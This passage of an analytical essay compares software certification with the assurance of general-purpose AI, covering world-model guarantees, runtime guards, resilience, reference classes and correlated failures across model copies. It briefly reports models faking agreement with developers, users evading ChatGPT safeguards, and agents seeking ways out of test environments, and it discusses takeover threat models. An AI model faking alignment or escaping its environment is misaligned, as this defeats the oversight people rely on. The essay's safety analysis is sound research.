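Instead of restricting the real setting, engineers could describe the world mathematically and prove that a system is safe in any world that fits the description. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this approach, which has three components:

- The world model W describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification R states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
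- The verifier produces a proof, or another guarantee that people can check, that the system satisfies R according to W.

In its probabilistic form, the guarantee for a system A is

P(A violates R, according to W) ≤ ε

where ε is a level of risk that society has ideally chosen through public deliberation. This has the same structure as Jackson's entailment, W, S ⊢ R, with the AI system in the place of the specification S. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to safety.

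Where engineers are uncertain, the world model should if possible allow for more dangers than really exist. This caution restricts what the system may do. In the emergency brake example from an earlier section, engineers who don't know whether the road will be wet have to assume that it is, and the guarantee then holds only up to 16 m/s instead of 20. If the world model allowed for every conceivable surprise, the car could do almost nothing.

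Dalrymple and colleagues accept this burden because they think tests can't provide enough confidence for powerful systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The comparison supports theory as a complement to testing, but it less clearly supports proofs about AI, since bridge builders needed a theory of loads and materials, not of everything people might do with a bridge.

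The weak point is the world model. The true probability of harm is at most

P(harm, if W is right) + P(W is wrong)

Suppose the verifier proves a bound of one in a billion, and the engineers are 99.9% sure that the world model leaves out nothing important. The bound and the remaining doubt add up to about one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the world model, so a better proof wouldn't help. To claim one in a billion overall, the engineers would have to put the chance of an important omission at about one in a billion too. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models with different probabilities, which handles uncertainty between known alternatives but not a danger that all of the models omit.

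For the office agent, engineers would have the same trouble writing W, and they would have to define improper disclosure in R. The broader requirement that a system never harms anyone needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise, although philosophers and computer scientists have made proposals.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the approach speculative. They think an accurate world model is difficult to build for one focused application and nearly impossible for a general-purpose tool whose contexts of use nobody knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area and describes them as still hard to build. It also includes a more modest idea, in which an AI system turns part of what it has learned into conventional code that engineers can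 verify. This suits some kinds of knowledge, such as how to steer a rocket, better than others, such as how a person recognises her mother's face.

Verification of AI already works in some narrow cases, including the small collision-avoidance networks on which Levy and Perl tested their estimates. But Bloomfield and Rushby caution that such proofs often rule out particular faults without showing that the network is correct. For example, engineers might prove that a slight blur never changes the label a network gives to a picture, but the label could still be wrong both with and without the blur.

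A more promising approach is to check an AI system's output instead of the system itself. If a language model proposes a train timetable, a conventional program can verify that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at the same time, however the model produced the timetable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar process in which a model translates an informal requirement into formal logic, a verification tool reports errors, and the model tries again until the tool accepts the result. Since the tool compares the translation only with its own rules, a person still has to check that it means what the customer wanted. An unusual design can also fall outside what a checking tool was built for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft with different left and right sides, which an aerodynamic simulator might not handle.

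AI systems have since become much better at producing work that a program can check. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs that a computer verified. But a problem in pure mathematics comes with all its premises, so AlphaProof didn't need a world model, and its success shows little about how to write W.

### Setting no boundary

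People manage without operating envelopes in much of life. A hospital relies on a new doctor's training, on colleagues who notice her mistakes, and on ways of correcting them, rather than on a list of every situation in which her judgment is valid. One might hope to treat a general-purpose model similarly.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two attitudes to the model in such a system. From the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers justify confidence in the AI itself by how they trained, tested and restricted it. From the "dependability" perspective, they trust the AI as little as possible and base the safety claim on simpler guards around it. Most real designs lie between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the AI's own behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end, but they admit that many guards need AI themselves to perceive what is going on.

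The case for trustworthiness is strongest where nobody can write a rule. A model with good judgment might be able to tell who is entitled to a document, even in a situation its developers never imagined. Developers try to instil such judgment by training a model on human feedback, or on feedback from a second model that applies a written list of principles. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test in which ChatGPT played a robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with heavy bags and reaching for a small child's hand. ChatGPT explained why the robot should offer to carry the bags instead of taking the child's hand. Bloomfield and Rushby find the answer impressive, but don't think such demonstrations show when the training will work or fail.

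They have several reasons for doubt. Further training for a specific purpose can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and some experiments suggest that models can fake agreement with their developers' aims. They also cite an example from Koopman that shows why good results in use may be misleading. Suppose two systems each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, nearly all of the first system's faults have appeared, and its developers can fix them. Only about 1,000 of the second system's faults have appeared, and fixing those reduces its failure rate by just 1%.

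Nobody knows which of these systems a large language model resembles. Bloomfield and Rushby expect minor failures to become rarer as models improve, but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect because a doctor's dangerous habit affects only her own patients, whereas thousands of hospitals may use copies of one model, all with the same dangerous flaw.

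A model that reliably follows its developers' intentions might still be unsafe. Khlaaf criticises AI researchers for equating safety with alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour match human values). She describes alignment as a kind of system requirement, and says safety engineers also have to look for harms that arise when a system meets its requirements. For example, an automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, with a separate safety requirement that it not force other drivers to brake hard as it does so.

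If developers can't prevent failures, society can try to recover from them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this resilience. They propose that citizens' groups, public agencies and companies monitor the effects of AI on society, including slow ones such as rising unemployment, and adapt as problems appear. For weapons, they mention surveillance, antidotes and controlled access to materials. Like the controls on suppliers, these measures don't require a list of the model's tasks.

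Resilience can work well for harms that people notice quickly and can undo. If an AI system overcharges 1,000 customers, the company can refund them and correct the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby say resilience doesn't directly apply where harm is existential, irreversible or otherwise highly consequential for society. In those cases they would use its methods for early warning, so that people can study near misses and impose controls before the first disaster. This helps only if a disaster has smaller precursors that someone recognises.

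Some small harms are irreversible too. Nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical record, even though society recovers easily. Whether resilience is an acceptable basis for deploying a system therefore depends on who bears the loss. For example, a hospital can't justify a preventable death by showing that it will learn from the mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that society recognised every new systemic hazard of recent computer systems only after it had done its harm, and that the rules that followed were ineffective or made things worse. Their examples include surveillance by advertisers, to which regulators responded with cookie warnings. "Every" is probably too strong, since some people warned about online advertising early on. But if the claim is even roughly right, better monitoring won't be enough unless institutions also respond faster than they have so far.

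### Combining the limits

A hospital could use several of these limits together. Its AI medical adviser might run on a model that can't help with biological weapons, answer only questions about medication, and pass every dose through a conventional program that rejects values outside the range for the patient's weight. The hospital could also review mistakes every week. Only the weekly review would catch a dose that is within the permitted range but wrong for the patient.

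The table compares the five proposals by what each offers for the four parts of a safety case that depend on an operating envelope.

| Limit | Premises | Hazard list | Failure rate | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Engineers can write them for one use, but users may not keep to it | Can be fairly complete for that use | Measurable until the model or its users change | Can block other tasks and check some outputs |
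| Capability | Few about users below the threshold, many above it | Named severe harms only | Tests measure success at dangerous tasks, not harm in use | Optional below the threshold, essential above it |
| Setting | Developers can check most of them directly | Escapes and other harm during the run, not after release | Little evidence, because there are few comparable runs | Network blocks, alerts and an enforced stop |
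| World model | Formal, and must cover every relevant effect | Whatever the specification rules out | Calculated, and valid only if the world model is right | A checker can reject outputs without a proof |
| None | Mostly unwritten | Grows as people discover harms | Measurable for common failures that people notice | Trained refusals, and monitoring of effects on society |

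## Is the comparison with certified software too optimistic or inapplicable?

A hospital that combines several limits on its AI adviser still has no long record to show how safe the result will be. Its managers might look at aircraft, reactors and trains instead, where certified software has an excellent record, and expect AI developers to match it. Written out, the argument is:

1. Developers who certified their software have kept deaths from software failures very rare.
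2. General-purpose AI is also software that can hurt people.
3. Its developers could go through a similar process with similar effort.
4. When people apply a similar process to similar things, they tend to get similar results.
5. So developers can probably make general-purpose AI about as safe.

Premise 1 is true if "software failure" means that a program departed from its requirements. It is weaker if failures also include false assumptions about the environment, such as those at Warsaw and on the 737 MAX. Premise 3 has a bigger problem. Certification relied on an operating envelope for its assumptions, hazard lists, failure rates and guards, and general-purpose AI mostly has no such envelope. People who accept these points can still disagree about the value of certified software's record.

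### Three readings of the record

One reading is that the record of certified software is too optimistic a guide. Very low failure rates took great effort even with a bounded operating envelope (assuring the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing it), so they will be harder to reach without one. This follows only if we also assume that removing the envelope, all else equal, never makes assurance easier.

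Another reading is that the record doesn't apply at all, because it measures how well a procedure works and nobody can carry out that procedure for a general-purpose model. The record would then justify neither alarm nor comfort about such models. Similarly, the survival rate after heart transplants is little guide to the chances of a patient who can't have one. Bloomfield and Rushby provide some support for this view. Of their eight steps of safety engineering, they consider five difficult for foundation models because nobody knows the environment, and another two difficult for any learned system because engineers don't understand well enough how it works. The remaining step, the assurance case, depends on the other seven.

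A third possibility is that the record of certified software applies to only part of the problem. It would then be relevant to the guards around a model and to bounded uses, such as an agent that only reads invoices, but not to the claim that a general-purpose model is safe wherever people use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of projects with an envelope succeed, meaning that the developers justify confidence in a bound on failures and the failures later observed stay within that bound.

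- If the record is too optimistic, the chance of success without an envelope is at most 90%. There is no floor, so 85%, 30% and 0% are all possible.
- If the record doesn't apply, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.
- If the record applies in part, the answer depends on the use. Suppose developers can confine 60 of a model's 100 planned uses to one task in one setting. About 54 of those should succeed. The record gives no estimate for the other 40, so the total could be anywhere from 54 to 94.

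Even the 54 is generous, since it assumes that engineers can certify a learned component as easily as conventional software.

Capping the chance of success at 90% doesn't change much. Someone who considers every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely expects 50%, and the cap lowers that expectation to 45%. If only 20% of projects with an envelope succeeded, the cap would lower it to 10%. So the better the record of certified software, the less alarming the cap is. The pessimistic reading is more worrying when applied to effort. If certifying a system took five years with an envelope, it should take at least five years without one, and AI developers replace their models every few months.

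Selection may also inflate the 90%, because developers mostly try to certify systems they think they can certify. Suppose engineers consider 100 functions, drop 40 as too hard to assure, and succeed with 54 of the other 60. They succeeded with 90% of the functions they attempted, but only 54% of those they considered. Companies want general-purpose AI partly for tasks that engineers used to leave to people, so the lower figure would be the fairer cap.

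The record seems to justify some alarm about general-purpose AI even if the 90% doesn't carry over, because it is also evidence about how well people foresee the conditions in which a system will work. Aircraft engineers had decades of experience with similar aircraft and still got requirements wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby rank hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case as the most failure-prone steps. General-purpose AI requires the same work for a far wider range of conditions.

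Splitting certified software's record by strategy strengthens the case for applying it to AI only in part. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish preventing faults, tolerating them at runtime, and recovering from failures. Certified software has relied mainly on prevention, with tolerance mostly for hardware faults and recovery as a last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby consider prevention infeasible for AI at present, so they rely mainly on guards. Most of the record therefore comes from a strategy that AI developers can't yet use.

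A smaller part of the comparison is more relevant. Engineers have long had to build critical systems with bought-in components of uncertain quality, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe their approach to AI as very similar to the methods developed for this. Engineers can put the same kind of guard around a component whose supplier keeps the source code secret as around a neural network, which is hard to understand even when all its parameters are visible.

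Levy and Perl also use part of the record, taking aviation's numerical targets as proof that measurable safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Those targets are a reasonable precedent for a braking camera, because an authority can fix its operating domain, but aviation has never set such a threshold for a system without a fixed domain.

### Is all else equal?

In one narrow sense, the extra premise is provable. Let E be a set of conditions, and let S(E) be the claim that a system fails no more often than some bound in each of them. If E' contains everything in E and more, then S(E') implies S(E), and so

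P(S(E')) ≤ P(S(E))

Extending the claim to more operating conditions can't make it more likely to be true, but operating a system under more conditions can lower its average failure rate. The lift from earlier sections fails once in 1,000 trips on emergency power. If an owner who used it only on emergency power starts using it on mains power too, where it fails less often, the average rate falls, although the emergency trips are as dangerous as before.

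The inequality also compares a system with itself, whereas the argument about AI compares a lift controller with a language model. Some of the differences favour AI. A general system may cope with situations its designers didn't foresee. The Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath because its software had misclassified the collision. A system with broader knowledge might have worked out that a person who had just disappeared in front of the car was probably under it.

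Suppose two journeys in every 1,000 involve something unforeseen. A narrow system makes no mistakes on ordinary journeys but fails on half of the others, or one journey in 1,000 overall. A general system handles 95% of the unforeseen situations but fails on a fraction e of ordinary journeys. The general system is safer if

0.998e + 0.002 × 0.05 < 0.001

which means that e must be below about 0.0009, or nine failures in 10,000 ordinary journeys.

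To use this in an assurance case, engineers would have to justify the 95%, but they can't draw a random sample of situations that nobody has thought of. They could hide some known situations from the developers and test the system on those, or record how a fleet handled each new type of event the first time it came up. Both would provide some evidence, but the second only after the system is in use. A general system might therefore be safer than a narrow one but harder to assure.

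The tolerable failure rate may also differ. If an assistant that suggests holiday itineraries can be wrong once in 1,000 answers, testers need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to support the claim that it meets that rate, instead of the three billion failure-free hours an aircraft system would need. For tasks like this, assurance without an envelope could be much easier than aircraft certification with one, although the profile of requests can still change.

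A lower target helps less with catastrophes. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone by default, asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors". This is far weaker than any aviation standard, but he thinks it is still too difficult to meet. Testers also can't count failures in a series of trials if the first failure ends the series.

### The dispute over engineering precedents

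In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare training a model to growing a plant, because developers adjust billions of numbers without knowing how these produce the model's behaviour (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). According to Adler's review, the book also lists "curses" that affected past engineering projects, such as space probes and nuclear reactors, to show how hard it is to succeed on the first try.

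Their companion website has a more detailed example, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, without a containment building. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below 1, the reaction dies out. Slightly above 1, it grows slowly enough for people to control, but at about 1.0065 it starts to grow too fast. Fermi went to 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from 1 to that point. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes, as he had predicted, and was about 16,000 times stronger when he shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

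Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks would not have helped much without it. They think nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Fermi could set a useful operating envelope because he knew from theory which quantity mattered and where the danger began. Someone without the theory could have limited the number of bricks, but wouldn't have known what number to choose.

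Good theory can still leave something out, as they acknowledge. The Castle Bravo nuclear test had three times the expected yield because its designers didn't know that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would add to the reaction. In Jackson's terms, the designers had made a false environment assumption.

In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI differs from precedents such as nuclear reactors, and write that the analogies "only apply in narrow ways". They accept that AI could be easier in one respect, since developers who knew what they were doing could shape how an AI works, whereas reactor engineers can't choose the laws of physics. They think most other differences make AI harder. For example, nuclear weapons don't plan or copy themselves, and other people can learn from a reactor accident.

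Their argument resembles the view that the record is too optimistic, but for different reasons. They stress the lack of understanding and of second chances rather than the lack of an operating envelope, and they are writing about superintelligence, not an office agent.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, because they are answering critics who accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. But their objection is partly right. Stories about failed projects illustrate ways engineers can fail, but they don't establish how often this happens, and Chicago Pile-1 worked the first time.

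In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects comparisons of machine learning with computer security and rocket science. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, join parts of different models, and add or remove skills by arithmetic on a model's internal numbers. A model doubled in size usually still works, often more robustly, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel tank without changing anything else would probably destroy the rocket. Pope also points out that experts in classical learning theory wrongly expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

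These facts are good reasons not to carry over intuitions about building rockets. They are less relevant to assurance, because researchers judge "little loss" by average performance. If a swap reduces accuracy from 99.0% to 98.9%, a researcher may be impressed by how little changed, but a certifier would note one more error in every 1,000 answers and want to know which answers were affected.

Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. The training process doesn't adapt to defeat its developers, so he considers a technique that produces good values 99% of the time close to a full solution. This is plausible for a single model. But if developers use the technique on 100 successive models, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 100 turn out well is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

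He accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. But he wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT wasn't trying to break its own restrictions. In 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their test environment. They were doing attack exercises with some safeguards off, so this doesn't show that ordinary training produces adversaries. But engineers can no longer assume that only users will try to get around a model's restrictions.

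Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* reports that they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. One of their arguments is that AI systems are "white boxes", since developers can read and change every number inside them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. Byrnes argues that even an easy technical solution might not prevent a takeover, because of competition and coordination problems. He also thinks most of the essay would no longer apply if developers trained future AI differently. One could answer that the essay's arguments need only a way to directly optimise a system's internals, not today's language models in particular.

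This dispute is mainly about whether developers can make AI safe. Assurance also requires them to justify their confidence that it is safe. Even if Pope and Belrose are right, a model could be safe without anyone being able to demonstrate it to a regulator. And a 1% chance of a catastrophic takeover, though optimistic for this debate, would be far too high for any certification standard.

### The reference class problem

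Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. An AI medical adviser is software, a medical product, a new technology and a source of professional advice. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the success rate is 90% for certified software projects, 60% for new medical products and 30% for ambitious computer projects. The adviser belongs to all three classes in some sense, so the forecast depends on which one the forecaster picks.

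Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that versions of this difficulty arise for any account of probability that can guide inferences and decisions, not just for those that define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who calls 90% a personal degree of belief still has to justify basing it on certified software.

Hájek separates two problems. The first is what an event's true probability could be if it changes with how the event is classified. He thinks this problem disappears if conditional probability is the basic notion. Success then has one probability given an envelope and another given no envelope, and neither has to be the probability of success as such. The second problem is which of these probabilities a person should act on, and he concedes that it remains.

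A traditional answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. For a 50-year-old smoker's life expectancy, this means using figures for smokers of that age, not for the whole population. For a general-purpose model certified to aviation standards in open-ended deployment, the narrowest class is empty, so a forecaster has to drop features of the case until the class has members. Dropping "made in 2026" might do little harm, but to reach certified software, the forecaster also has to drop "has no operating envelope", which affects every part of the assurance argument.

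Hájek's problem therefore doesn't make all comparisons useless. A bounded use of AI shares more of the relevant features with certified software than an unbounded use does, and Waymo's record is a closer comparison for a new robotaxi service than for a chatbot. For the general claim, it makes sense to look at reference classes that never had a fixed operating envelope.

### Doctors, medicines and computer security

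Medical examiners test a small part of what a doctor will meet and rely on her to handle the rest. This works partly because examiners know a lot about people. A doctor who can explain the right dose for an adult will probably also know to check before treating a newborn. Examiners know much less about how well a language model's exam results predict its performance in practice. Language models have passed medical licensing exams and still made elementary mistakes.

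An approved medicine's label defines an operating envelope by stating the disease, the dose and the patients who should not take it, but in many countries doctors may prescribe outside that envelope. Regulators approve some medicines on evidence from trials without knowing exactly how they work, which makes medicine an attractive precedent for neural networks. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. A side effect that kills one in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed until after approval, so regulators keep collecting reports.

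Clinical trials have the same difficulty with conditions that nobody sampled. In the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide to pregnant women without adequately testing its effects on unborn children, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of them. A medicine also stays the same after its trial, while a developer may replace a model within months.

Computer security is the most discouraging comparison. In a 2024 report for the Institute for Security and Technology on the systems that control American nuclear weapons, Nancy Leveson calls the number of intrusions in today's systems "appalling and unacceptable". She thinks only the most basic techniques have been highly successful, such as disconnecting a critical system from outside networks (an air gap). In other words, security has worked best where engineers restored a boundary. For the most crucial nuclear systems, she would exclude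 "unassurable technologies like AI".

| Class | Premises | Hazard list | Failure rate | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed professionals | Mostly unwritten, based on how people usually behave | Long experience, never complete | Known for some common procedures | Colleagues, pharmacists and referral to specialists |
| Approved medicines | Stated on the label, but doctors can depart from it | Known side effects, with later additions | Measured in trials, but not for rare harms | Check-ups, reports of side effects and withdrawal |
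| Computer security | Written descriptions of likely attackers, who try to get round them | Known flaws, with a steady supply of new ones | Past rates can mislead because attackers adapt | Firewalls, monitoring and repairs |

A general-purpose model resembles a doctor in the breadth of its work, a medicine in how poorly people understand its mechanism, and a computer network in the attacks it faces. None of these classes has all four supports in full. Society tolerates doctors, medicines and networks without a fixed envelope, but it accepts much higher failure rates from them than from flight-control software.

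Another possible comparison is with protection against dishonest insiders, since an AI agent, like an insider, already has access to the company's systems. *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* finds useful ideas for controlling AI in this field, but no systematic way to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Organisations mostly rely on checklists, common sense and some attempts to break their own defences.

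### Many copies of one model

Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas doctors differ in their training, habits and blind spots. It may therefore be fair to demand bounded operating conditions for AI even though people work without them.

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals makes a certain dosing error on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the hospitals together make about one a day, and they would make more than ten in a day less than once in 200,000 years. If instead every hospital uses the same model, and the error comes from an occasional faulty update that lasts a day, there may be no errors for almost three years and then 1,000 in one day. The average is the same, but 1,000 errors in one day could exhaust the supply of an antidote or the beds in intensive care.

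Shared mistakes also weaken mutual checking. If a doctor misses one dangerous prescription in 100 and a colleague independently misses one in 100, both miss about one in 10,000. If a second copy of the model repeats half of the first copy's misses, the pair misses one in 200. More generally, when any two of n copies have errors with correlation ρ, their average varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

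independent copies. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. The 0.2 is invented, and the true figure would depend on the task and on how each hospital sets up its copy.

Ordinary software already fails in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash as a reason to analyse how companies distribute updates. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of computers around the world, and airlines and hospitals had to cancel flights and appointments.

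Pope argues that enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and that what matters is that good people try to avoid such situations. He thinks developers could give AI a similar preference. That might help, but a request that gets past the defences of one copy of an AI model will often work on every copy, whereas an attacker who wears down one doctor affects only her patients.

Copying has advantages too. Testers can examine one model instead of 1,000 doctors, and developers can fix a flaw in every copy. Hospitals could also use models from several developers, although models trained on similar data may share some of their mistakes. Or the developer could give each new version to ten hospitals a week before the other 990. This would catch a flaw that shows up within days, but not one that affects a drug those ten hospitals rarely prescribe.
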